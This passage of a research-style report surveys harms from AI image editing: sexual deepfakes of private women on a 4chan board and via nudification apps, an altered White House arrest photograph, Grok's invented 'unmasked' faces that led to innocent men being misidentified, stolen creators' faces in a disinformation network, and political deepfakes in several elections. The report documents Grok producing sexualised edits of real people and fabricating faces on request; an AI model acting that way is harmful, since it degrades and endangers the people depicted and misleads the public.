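X's own software makes these edits on request, while on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, other users make them. Someone posts an ordinary photograph and briefly describes what they want. A user with the right software then picks a request and replies with the result. Regulars call these users "wizards". Over 41 days in early 2026, the researchers identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on the board, a third of them videos.

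The finding that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities holds up reasonably well. An AI system sorted the targets and agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images. If it mislabels celebrities and non-celebrities at the same rate, the true share is about 58%. If every error went the same way, the share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. The lower end is more likely than the upper if the system often fails to recognise minor celebrities. This is plausible because the researchers counted any influencer with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity.

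Requests show demand more directly than finished pictures do. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests, 74.8% of them for people who were not celebrities. They could match only 22.6% of all requests to an answer, but the real rate is likely higher because their face-matching software missed unclear faces. The matched share was slightly higher for celebrities (25.2%) than for other people (21.7%).

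Cui and colleagues take these figures to suggest that users mostly target people in their own social circles. They may well be right, but the data do not prove it, because a photograph of an unknown woman could show a classmate or a stranger whose account the requester follows. The best support comes from the wizards' rules. Some wizards accepted only pictures of people the requester knew in real life, and some required the woman's name and her relationship to the requester before considering a picture.

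As on X, a small group sustained much of the activity. Most people on the board post anonymously, but 61 users with recognisable names posted 4,981 of the items, about a fifth of the total. One of them posted 780, and requests jumped whenever that user opened a new thread. Seventeen of the 61 also taught others how to make such pictures, so the board would probably continue if they left.

Pictures of private people rarely appeared outside the thread where they were first posted, whereas pictures of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads. This helps explain why earlier researchers, who looked at large public sites, saw so few private targets. It also means many of the women pictured on the board have probably never heard of it.

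### Adapters and paid services

Wizards and their customers can use ready-made identity adapters, but these mostly serve people who want pictures of celebrities. Hawkins and colleagues found that users had downloaded the almost 35,000 publicly available models of real people a total of nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, but a maker who wants downloads has good reason to choose a celebrity.

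In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found that about 15% of the 221,304 adapters on CivitAI, the main site for sharing them, copied particular people. That is roughly 33,000 adapters, close to the count by Hawkins and colleagues. Wagner and Cetinic also found that the share of images on the site rated above "safe for all ages" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This rise is better evidence about the site's culture than about deepfakes, because a great many of those images show cartoon characters.

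The links that users shared on 4chan follow the same pattern. Among them, Cui and colleagues found 864 adapters that each copied one person and were described as sexual by their publishers. Of these, 98.6% depicted female celebrities. Hosting sites had deleted many such models, but 63% of the models in one archive were still available there after being deleted elsewhere.

Hardly anyone publishes an adapter trained to depict a neighbour, so commercial tools that need only one photograph matter more for private targets. Gibson and colleagues, in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), examined 20 websites that undress people in uploaded photographs, some of which also place them in sexual positions. The price can be as low as $0.06 a picture, according to Cui and colleagues. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, describes a post on X that invited readers to think of people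 in their own lives by asking whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour, or a girl they knew, without clothes.

### Schools and surveys

Many of the known cases involve pupils, since a school brings together hundreds of young people who have one another's photographs. The best-known wave came to light in South Korea in August 2024, when students and journalists exposed Telegram chat rooms, many organised by school or university, where members traded sexual deepfakes of girls and women they knew. According to South Korean police, about four in five of the suspects they caught for such offences that year were teenagers.

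Surveys suggest that pupils elsewhere also know of the problem. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. Neither figure measures how many pupils were victims, because a whole year group can hear about a single picture and "experience" could include only having seen one.

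Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Of these, 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 2% said that they had made one. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been targets of sexualised deepfakes within a year.

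Adults report lower rates. Umbach, Henry, Beard and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*; 2.2% said they had been victims and 1.8% admitted to victimising someone else. The survey predates Grok's image editing and the cheapest tools that need only one photograph, so today's rates may well be higher.

These surveys are good evidence that sexualised edits affect more than a few people, but they don't measure the rate precisely. People can only report pictures they know about, so someone whose photograph went no further than a 4chan thread will answer "no" in good faith. Those who make the pictures have an obvious reason to deny it. Both would push the figures down. But when only one or two respondents in a hundred say yes, a handful who misread the question or answered as a joke can noticeably raise the figure.

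The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to get it removed, recorded 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but a rise this large must mostly reflect new material, and it coincides with the arrival of good video models. The count does not show how many real children the videos depict, because one child can appear in many videos and some videos may depict no real child.

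### What is known of motives

Researchers know much more about what people ask for than about why they ask. Most requesters seem to be men. Bouchaud examined the profiles of people who asked Grok for images and found that 83% of the faces in their profile pictures looked male. First names gave almost the same result. But fewer than a third of the profiles showed a face, and the figure covers all image requests, sexual or not.

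Sexual gratification was almost certainly the motive for many of the requests. But people made them in public, under the woman's own post, when Grok's app offered more explicit pictures in private, so part of the appeal must have been the audience. The Guardian reported on about 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, nearly three quarters of which asked for images of real women or minors without their consent. Users coached one another on wording and suggested further changes to each other's pictures. Some of the requests that Bouchaud recorded were degrading without being sexual, which suggests that humiliation was also an aim in itself. The surge came right after Musk's bikini picture, which suggests that many people were simply joining in with a craze.

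Cui and colleagues identify two motives among the wizards on 4chan, reputation and money. Regulars who answer many requests become known and attract more of them, and some attach contact details to their free pictures to sell private commissions. Knowing that the target is a real person in somebody's life also seems to be part of the attraction for at least some wizards, since the questions about her name and her relationship to the requester are not needed to alter a photograph.

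Nearly all of this evidence comes from reading posts. People on an anonymous board may boast, and someone who asks for a picture of a former girlfriend need not say whether the motive is desire, revenge or a dare. Interviews could separate these motives, but the people most willing to talk to a researcher are unlikely to be typical requesters.

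## Non-sexual edits: false evidence, false identification and borrowed faces

Non-sexual edits of ordinary people's faces do most of their damage when somebody believes them, whereas a sexualised edit can hurt someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. The person harmed by a non-sexual edit is often someone other than the person pictured or the person deceived. In the best-documented cases, someone altered a genuine photograph to change what it showed, asked a model to reveal a face the camera never recorded, or used a stranger's face to deliver a message.

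### An altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. Four days earlier, she had helped lead a protest that disrupted a church service in St Paul. The protesters chose the church because one of its pastors was also an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Levy Armstrong is a well-known local activist, so she is not strictly a private individual.

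Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph on X that showed Levy Armstrong in handcuffs with a neutral expression. About half an hour later, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, the White House posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong seemed to be sobbing, with tears running down her face. The caption called her a "far-left agitator". Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version.

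The evidence that the tears are false is unusually good, because a member of the same government had published the original. Levy Armstrong's husband also filmed the arrest. The Associated Press report *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) describes more than seven minutes of video in which she talks to the agents and never appears to cry. One agent, who was also filming her, told her that his recording would not go on Twitter and added, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

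It is less clear who made the edit and with what tool. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that image searches found no copy older than the White House's post. The Intercept also checked the picture with SynthID, which detects the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools leave in images. The first check indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later one classed it as authentic, and Google could not explain the difference. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that someone had probably used AI. If Noem had not posted the original, a reporter who ran only the later check could have wrongly concluded that Levy Armstrong had wept.

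When CBS News asked whether the photograph was altered, the White House press office sent a link to a post by one of its spokesmen, Kaelan Dorr: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Calling the picture a meme implies that viewers knew it was a joke. But the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears* notes that the post containing the picture did not disclose the change. People under arrest often cry, so a casual viewer could not have told from the scene that it was satire. Many people who replied on X said that it looked manipulated, but they are hardly a fair sample of those who saw the post.

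Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said that the picture would prejudice potential jurors. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that some people might take her apparent weakness and fear for guilt. Another defence lawyer, Ron Kuby, told it that he did not expect any judge to dismiss the charges or impose a serious penalty over the picture. Kushner also called the picture a "huge insult". A clear label would have protected the jury pool but not removed the insult, because the government would still have been mocking a woman it was prosecuting.

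The defence also used the edit. The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court* describes a filing in which Kushner cited it as evidence of the government's bad faith, said it darkened the defendant's face, and asked the court to loosen the conditions of her release. Burris's *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* reports that the two sides were still arguing over the indictment in November, so any effect on a jury is still to come.

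### Faces that the camera never recorded

Two weeks before that arrest, a masked ICE agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, 37. Users on X gave Grok stills from a bystander's video and asked it to "unmask" the agent, and Grok generated a sharp picture of a bare-faced man. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture began to circulate that evening along with a name, Steve Grove. By the next morning, people online were attacking at least two men with that name. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, and the other, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. Journalists soon identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

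In *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, a fact-check for the American site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) reports that the gun-shop owner had never been to Minnesota. Meta still removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. Tuquero notes that the owner resembles the man in the pictures, although the owner told a local newspaper that his own hair is 20 inches long.

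Nobody has established how the name became attached to the picture. CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) cites NPR as saying that the picture contributed to the false identification, but NPR reported only that the origin of the name was unclear. Someone may have looked for a man who matched the face, or the name may have come from elsewhere and the picture made it more convincing. The publisher seems to have been misidentified simply because he had the same name. His newspaper suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public images and records, told CTV News Channel that the people making such pictures were ordinary users who wanted to find out what had happened. Both could be right, since the people who asked Grok for a face may not be the people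 who spread the name.

No software could have done what the users asked, because light from the agent's nose and mouth never reached the camera. Any nose and mouth that would fit under the mask are consistent with the video. The model fills in features that match the visible part of the face, based on other people's faces in its training data. Tuquero found other versions of the picture in which the man was smiling or had both hands on his phone, as one would expect if each version was a separate guess.

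A blurred face differs from a masked one because some information survives, though usually far too little. *Super-Identity Convolutional Neural Network for Face Hallucination* (2018) tackles faces of 12 by 14 pixels, which it enlarges eight times in each direction. That turns 168 pixels into 10,752, so each original pixel has to become a block of 64. In a simple model of blur, the brightness y of the original pixel is the average of the 64 finer ones:

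y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₄) / 64

The picture therefore supplies 168 equations for 10,752 unknowns. If a pixel has a brightness of 100, its block could be an even grey, or half of it could be 50 and the other half 150, which might be the edge of an eyebrow. An enormous number of different faces satisfy all 168 equations. Bayes' rule describes how a model should choose among them:

P(face | pixels) ∝ P(pixels | face) × P(face)

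The first term on the right measures how well a face fits the recorded pixels, and the second measures how common such a face is in the model's training data. When many faces fit equally well, the result depends on the second term, so the model produces a likely face instead of the right one. If a mask hides the mouth, the first term is nearly the same for every possible mouth, so the generated mouth depends almost entirely on what usually goes with the visible features.

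Engineers call this problem "face hallucination". *FH-GAN* (2019) reports that standard training for enlarging pictures tends to lose the details that identify a person. Its method runs recognition software on both the enlarged face and the true one during training, and penalises the model when the two results differ. Such training helps, and the 2018 paper reports that its method made very small faces considerably easier to recognise. But the researchers could check their results against the true face, which someone with only a blurry still of a suspect cannot do.

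Grok sometimes filled in missing details very badly. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released grainy pictures of a suspect, and users asked Grok to sharpen them. PolitiFact found that Grok turned an American flag design into a white patch with random shapes and altered the suspect's sunglasses. When asked to improve one of the results, Grok produced a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. A Utah sheriff's office shared one of the enhanced pictures, which bore a Grok watermark, as a "much clearer image of the suspect" and later added a correction.

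The watermark showed the sheriff's office that AI had been used, and most labels for synthetic images show only that. It didn't help, presumably because whoever posted the picture thought of AI as a way to get a clearer picture. A useful label for this kind of image would have to state that the face is invented.

Invented faces can also fuel conspiracy theories after the police have named a suspect. *Computer, Enhance*, a commentary on the practice, cites a CBS News count of ten posts containing faces Grok had generated for the suspect before the public knew the name of Tyler Robinson, the man later arrested. Robinson looked nothing like the generated faces, and conspiracy theorists took the mismatch as a sign that something was wrong with the official account.

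After a shooting at an Idaho restaurant in August 2026, the *New York Post* made the same mistake as the sheriff's office. It published a picture that supposedly showed the gunman, Chad Williams, and credited an X user who had described it as "enhanced". That user's post drew more than 1.4 million views. Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, found what looked like a blurrier version on Facebook and Reddit. A college photograph of Williams that ABC News published two days later showed different features. Williams was dead and the police had already named him, so the main danger was to any living man who resembled the picture.

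Enhancement can also change what a person appears to be doing. Later in January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti. Videos show him holding a phone before the agents tackled him, but a widely shared AI image showed him with a gun. PolitiFact thinks the image may have come from a request to enhance a screenshot. If so, the user may have created false evidence against Pretti by accident. Another sharpened still of the shooting was shared thousands of times even though it showed an agent with no head, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online*.

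### Borrowed faces

In June 2026 Ashley Hetherington, an American content creator, posted a TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. In October an Instagram account called Raven posted a video in which Hetherington appeared to discuss Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. Someone had taken 21 seconds of her video, redrawn her lips to fit an AI voice, and looped the clip forwards and backwards for 200 seconds. Steel (2026) compared the copy with the original pixel by pixel in *Stolen Faces*, a McGill University report. On a scale where 1 means identical, the hair scored 0.90, the eyes 0.84 and the mouth only 0.61.

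The McGill team found the same format, captions and typing errors on at least 293 accounts, 257 of them on TikTok and the rest on Instagram. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, these accounts posted 3,201 videos, which were played 22.1 million times. Most of the videos (84%) concerned Canada, and the trade war with the United States accounted for 71% of the plays. The most-played story, an invented "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump, drew 5.1 million plays. None of the videos disclosed the use of AI, and TikTok's own label appeared on only 4% of those built from real creators' footage.

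The number of plays does not measure how many people watched the videos or whether they believed them. The total also covers every video from the network, including any that did not use a real creator's face. Even so, the operation was clearly large, growing from three active accounts posting two videos a day to 157 posting 108.

The network's operators are unknown. The accounts' activity doesn't match North American hours and drops off during the night in East and Southeast Asia. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, which is a lead but not proof. Steel found no visible way for the network to make money. Its message was also inconsistent. One account used a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh for six scripts, and made him say in one that Canada's economy was collapsing and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States. This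 looks more like an attempt to get attention, or to cause division in general, than a campaign for one side.

Only some of the creators are Canadian, and their fame probably matters less than one might expect. Few Canadians who came across Raven's video would have recognised Hetherington. Her face gave it the look of an ordinary person talking sincerely to a camera. A viewer who later learned that she never said those words might still believe the claims about tariffs. Cole Bennett, by contrast, comments on Alberta's politics to hundreds of thousands of followers. He told Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, that followers had sent him videos with his face and someone else's words. These could mislead people about Bennett himself as well as about the referendum, and his living depends on what his followers think he believes.

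An operator can avoid impersonating anyone by inventing the speaker. *AI Deepfake MCs Are Fooling Millions on TikTok With Fake News* (Cole, 2026) describes 30 TikTok accounts that uploaded more than 550 videos with AI-generated news presenters. Viewers may be just as misled by a presenter who resembles no real person, but there is no impersonated person to object or produce the original video.

Fraudsters, by contrast, need a face that people already trust. During Canada's 2025 election, scam advertisements on Facebook combined deepfakes of politicians with imitations of news sites, according to *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams*, from McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The imitation sites borrow journalists' authority, much as the false newsreader in the Connolly video did, and a doctor's face could lend similar authority to a worthless remedy. The centre's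 follow-up, *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, found that by the morning of 24 April Meta had removed 41% of the fraudulent pages the centre had identified, and 55% by the end of that day, but slightly altered deepfakes of Prime Minister Mark Carney kept reappearing.

The centre argues that Meta could easily do better, because a small, freely available model recognised a politician's likeness in 90% of the advertisements. Such a model could pick out advertisements for a closer check, but it couldn't identify the fakes by itself, because genuine campaign advertisements also contain politicians' faces. A platform would also find it much harder to pick out advertisements that use the face of a little-known creator or a family doctor, which the model has not been trained to recognise.

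Such a fraud mostly harms the person deceived. Ahmed (2026), in *The Deepfake Watchlist*, relays a CTV News report about Judy Skene, an 86-year-old in Ontario who lost more than $900,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a fake Carney. Ahmed runs a deepfake-detection company and has a reason to publicise such cases, but the account is Skene's own. Carney lost little by comparison. In Hetherington's case, the person impersonated was harmed more. The network used her face to deliver a script she had nothing to do with, while any one viewer may have lost only a few minutes or come away with a false idea about tariffs.

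Fraudsters can use a video call to target one person. In 2024 an employee in the finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a call in which every other participant was synthetic, and then authorised a transfer of about $25 million. The fraudsters deceived the employee, impersonated real people and took the company's money. Raza calls it the most widely reported case of its kind, but does not say whether the figures on the screen could respond live or were clips prepared in advance. The difference matters for anyone planning a defence, since an unexpected question would expose a recording. Raza reports that scams that clone only a voice are more common.

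### Why nobody knows how common these edits are

Researchers have counted these cases far less systematically than sexual ones. Bouchaud and the Center for Countering Digital Hate could run software over 20,000 Grok pictures because a bikini is visible in the picture. But a picture of Levy Armstrong in tears doesn't show whether she really cried. To count false evidence, someone has to find out what really happened in each case, usually by locating the original. The McGill team could count one network's videos only because the network repeated its captions and typing errors, and the total doesn't cover any other network.

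Incident databases don't fill the gap, since they mostly record what reporters have already noticed. The OECD's *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester's Image, Sparking Misinformation Controversy* (2026) is a single entry, regardless of how many people saw the picture. The AI Incident Database lists NPR's story under one incident, although many users asked Grok to unmask the agent and at least two men were harmed as a result. Fraud is better recorded because victims report losses, but Raza warns that no source of data on deepfake harm is comprehensive and that police statistics can count synthetic impersonation under older categories of fraud.

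Raza ranks sexual images first among deepfake harms by number of victims, which is probably right given the surveys of young people. But Raza's categories have no obvious place for an altered arrest photograph or an invented face, so we can't tell from the ranking whether such pictures are rare or just uncounted.

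## Altered videos of politicians speaking

Someone who fakes a video of a politician usually needs that particular politician, because the words carry weight only if they seem to come from a person with power or a claim to it. By contrast, the fake video of Ashley Hetherington talking about Canadian job losses could have used almost any sincere-looking stranger. The effects a fake video of a politician can have depend on what it falsifies. Some videos spread false news about the vote, and others invent a confession or a political position. A few reword remarks the politician really made and have a synthetic likeness deliver them.

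### False news about the vote

The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly is the clearest recent case of false news about voting. The account's name, "RTÉ News AI", gave some indication that the video was AI-generated, but a viewer could easily have taken it for a new service from the broadcaster. According to *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026), the video also urged Connolly's supporters not to vote. Meta and YouTube removed it, and Connolly won the election.

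The video may have fooled some voters even though she won, because she was so far ahead that many supporters could have stayed at home without costing her the presidency. Vijay Rangarajan, who runs the UK's Electoral Commission, told a panel in October 2026 that a similar fake in a British election "will move a significant amount of votes". The Irish result neither supports nor refutes that prediction, but a fake withdrawal would matter more in a close race.

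False news about voting is at least easy to check, because a candidate can appear in person and an election authority can confirm that the polls will open. The authority can also act without taking sides. Rangarajan said that the Commission should deal with statements that could undermine the running of the election, and should not judge what candidates claim about each other.

The Commission tested a warning system during local elections in May 2026. An AI model analysed about 3 million posts and flagged 147. Staff found ten of those "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police. The ten were about one in 300,000 of the posts analysed, and Rangarajan said they had no great effect. The true number may be higher, since the figures don't show how many misleading posts the model missed. They also don't show how many of the ten were deepfakes. Still, staff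 can read 147 posts quickly, so the Commission's aim of warning a candidate within three hours looks realistic. The Commission doesn't wait to learn who made a post, since that can take weeks or months.

AI-generated videos can spread false news about voting without showing a politician's face. Crónica Central's *Se extienden vídeos generados por IA que alimentan el bulo del fraude* (2026) reports that, before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026, the fact-checkers at Maldita.es found AI-generated videos alleging that someone was rigging the postal vote.

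### Invented confessions and positions

In the same Spanish campaign, the conservative People's Party, then the main opposition, made a deepfake and posted it under its own name. In the video, published in October 2026, people linked to the governing Socialists seem to admit wrongdoing. Barrionuevo (2026), in *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE*, counts six of them. Sky TG24's *Deep fake in campagna elettorale, la mossa inedita dei popolari* (2026) describes a series of such videos and calls the move unprecedented.

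Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026) relays The Guardian's description of the video. A deepfake of Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, talks about getting a university post thanks to his job. A deepfake of José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, a former prime minister, talks about hiding jewellery in a safe. Both lines allude to ongoing investigations in which Gómez and Zapatero deny any wrongdoing. Other figures seem to admit to taking kickbacks and soliciting prostitutes. One line, also the headline of El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026), translates roughly as "If taking kickbacks is for lefties, I'm a lefty." A tiny, nearly transparent notice at the bottom disclosed the use of AI. The video had nearly 2 million views by 23 October.

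Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation, called the video "a colossal lie" and said that people who aren't used to AI could very easily mistake it for reality. The Socialists complained to the national electoral board, which found no breach of the transparency that parties owe voters and saw no reason to involve prosecutors (Aduriz, 2026, *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Tellado*). Gómez also filed a complaint, which a judge rejected four days after the election. The judge treated the video as political criticism protected by freedom of expression, although it attributed to her a sentence she never said (Barrionuevo, 2026, *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*).

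A third complaint came from Leire Díez, a former Socialist party member. Her likeness in the video alludes to accusations that she worked to undermine judges and police. She accuses the People's Party (PP) of public slander, harm to her moral integrity and digital identity theft, according to El Plural's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por utilizar su identidad* (2026). Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026) reports that a civil court in Madrid has since summoned the party to a conciliation hearing with her.

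Deepfake videos that spread in August 2026 showed two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks, a position they do not hold. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found the videos on pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, where they drew about 130,000 views within two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The article argues that such videos can create doubt even if they fool only some viewers. That is possible, but the view count is poor evidence for it, because many subscribers to pro-Kremlin channels presumably wanted Ukraine to surrender already, and their views don't show that any Ukrainians lost heart.

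These cases involve an opposition party, an anonymous account and channels aligned with a state at war. Researchers in 2019 mostly worried about anonymous makers, but a party that publishes an altered video under its own name has some advantages. It already has followers, so it doesn't need luck to reach a large audience. Removing its campaign video in the weeks before an election also looks like interference, so platforms can't do that as easily as they can delete an impostor's account. Unlike an anonymous maker, though, the party has to defend the video in public.

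### Real remarks in a synthetic mouth

In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for a US Senate seat in Texas, released an advertisement in which a realistic AI copy of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivers some of Talarico's most controversial statements. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that the advertisement combines remarks Talarico really made about biological sex, God and Christianity, sometimes out of context, and changes some of his wording.

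This is harder to classify than a false withdrawal or an invented confession because the words, the context and the performance can each be true or false separately. If a synthetic Talarico read out a full, accurate quotation, only the performance would be false, as when an actor reads from a court transcript. If the quotation were accurate but cut short, it would resemble the genuine clips that campaigns have trimmed for decades. If the wording changed too, it would be a misquotation. Paxton's advertisement does some of each, so no single classification fits all of it. Even the definition of a deepfake doesn't make clear whether the term covers a sentence that Talarico did say, but on another occasion.

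The synthetic likeness makes the altered words harder to spot. A video of a man speaking in one continuous take has none of the marks that newspapers use to show where a quotation was shortened or where the reporter's words begin. Viewers cannot tell which phrases are Talarico's and which come from Paxton's campaign, and they may also assume that the tone and facial expression are his.

The target also has a harder time replying. Connolly could deny everything in one sentence, but Talarico would have to explain which words were his and what he had said before and after them, and in doing so he would repeat the remarks his opponent wanted voters to hear. As with the invented faces, a label that mentions only AI would not help, because viewers still would not know whether the words were accurate.

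The likeness may not have helped Paxton. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to use the quotations alone, since voters on both sides distrust AI. Other campaigns have evidently judged differently. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, identified more than 200 AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. The vast majority were tied to Republicans, and many did not disclose that they were AI-generated. In the 2024 elections, the project had identified less than $50,000 of spending on such advertisements. The two findings can't be used to calculate a growth rate because the first is a number of advertisements and the second is an amount spent. Both also cover all kinds of AI advertisements, many of which may not imitate anyone.

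### Where satire ends

Impressionists have always put false words into politicians' mouths, but few people call it disinformation, because the audience can tell it is an impression. In March 2025, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Spain's People's Party posted an AI parody called "Corruption Island". It copied the opening of a reality dating show and put a bare-chested Prime Minister Sánchez on a beach with his wife and several associates in swimwear. Viewers could tell that the scene was fictional, but the party withdrew the video after complaints from the Dominican Republic, where it was set. The cartoonish AI videos for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, were also easy to recognise as fictional.

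The confession video of October 2026 looks much more like a recording. Borja Sémper, a People's Party spokesman, defended it by saying "everyone can see" it was a way to highlight Socialist hypocrisy. Most of the nine legal experts the newspaper El País consulted thought the video was lawful, given its label and satirical tone. One, Íñigo Navarro, said that in context everyone knows the people in it didn't say those things.

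That argument works well for viewers who watch the whole video on the party's own account, because they can expect that a politician wouldn't confess to crimes in an opponent's advertisement. It is weaker for someone who receives a ten-second excerpt in a family chat group. The excerpt shows a former prime minister talking about hidden jewellery, and the nearly transparent notice won't stay legible after much cropping or compression. López and Sémper may therefore each be right about different viewers.

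The party wanted its audience to disbelieve the confessions and believe the accusations behind them. Satire often works like this, but these accusations are still under investigation and the video treats them as proven, a further problem that no label would solve. José Javier Olivas, who researches populism at Spain's National University for Distance Education, objected that the video puts words in people's mouths and therefore "qualifies for disinformation".

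A reasonable test for satire is whether the video still works once viewers know that the scene never happened. "Corruption Island" passes, as does the confession video if viewers see it in its original setting. The Connolly bulletin fails completely, because viewers who know the withdrawal was fake have no reason to stay at home. Paxton's advertisement would partly pass because some of the remarks are real, but the reworded parts depend on viewers believing they are Talarico's own words, so they would be hard to defend as satire.

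Campaigns have an incentive to call their altered videos satire, since many American states regulate obvious satire more lightly than deceptive deepfakes. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican advertisement in the race for governor because it lacked a warning label. The Republican candidate replied that it was satire.

Campaigners can invent a person instead of altering a video of a politician, which leaves no real person to deny saying the words. In Brazil's 2026 presidential race, a supporter of the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro created "Dona Maria", an elderly Black woman who complained about the governing Workers' Party. One Instagram account devoted to her had 730,000 followers by April, according to *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026). In October Eduarda Campopiano, an incoming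 state legislator, posted an unlabelled AI image of a Black woman cleaning a São Paulo street after a Workers' Party protest, and it drew 2 million views. Such images may mislead as many voters as an altered video of a politician would.

### How far synthetic images travelled in Canada's 2025 election

Famous cases give little evidence of what is typical. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts containing images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the election on 28 April. On X they searched for terms such as the party leaders' names and left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. They call any AI-generated image a "deepfake", whether or not it shows a real person, and they did not study video, so their results are only indirect evidence about altered speeches.

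Researchers trained a detector on more than 5 million images and used it to score each picture in the social media data. When tested on 1,057 genuine and 163 synthetic images from the same data, it correctly identified 99.2% of the genuine images and 77.9% of the synthetic ones. A language model that can read images then sorted the flagged posts into seven categories by apparent purpose, and another model estimated each poster's politics from their five most recent posts.

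| Platform | Images | Flagged as synthetic | Share flagged | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 121,168 | 9,516 | 7.9% | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 1,441 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 48 | 3.3% | 7 of 62 | 0 of 41 |
| All | 187,778 | 11,005 | 5.9% | 3.9% | 9.2% |

Livernoche and colleagues consider 5.9% an underestimate because the detector misses some synthetic images. It also flags some genuine ones, and in a collection that is mostly genuine these add up. If p is the true share of synthetic images, the share flagged should be

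0.779 × p + 0.008 × (1 − p) = 0.059

which gives p ≈ 6.6%. The overall figure is indeed slightly low. But about one flagged image in eight would be genuine, and on Bluesky, where synthetic images are rarer, more than one in three would be. The same sum puts Bluesky's true rate at about 1.8%, below the reported 2.2%. These corrections are rough, since the detector's false-alarm rate comes from only eight mistakes.

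Overall, right-leaning accounts shared synthetic images more than twice as often as left-leaning ones (9.2% against 3.9%), but much of that difference comes from where they post. About 94% of the right-leaning accounts' images were on X, where synthetic images were common among all groups, while more than half of the left-leaning accounts' images were on Bluesky. Within X, the gap narrows to 9.7% against 6.4%, and on Bluesky, left-leaning accounts shared synthetic images slightly more often.

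Most synthetic images reached few people. Livernoche and colleagues looked up the view counts on X six months later and found that synthetic images made up 7.9% of the images but received 0.5% of the views. The average synthetic image received about a seventeenth as many views as the average image of any other kind. Politically harmful synthetic images received 0.1% of views. The low reach may be due more to the accounts than to the images, since the accounts that posted the most synthetic images mostly had modest followings. The same picture posted by a party's official account could reach far more people, as the Spanish video did.

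Realistic fabrications, which imitate news photographs or real events, were less common but drew more views than most other categories of synthetic image. They drew more views than mocking, hateful and conspiratorial images but fewer than harmless and non-political ones, and synthetic images as a whole drew fewer views than genuine ones. Some of the most realistic fabrications are probably missing from the data, because the detector misses a fifth of fakes and is likely to miss those.

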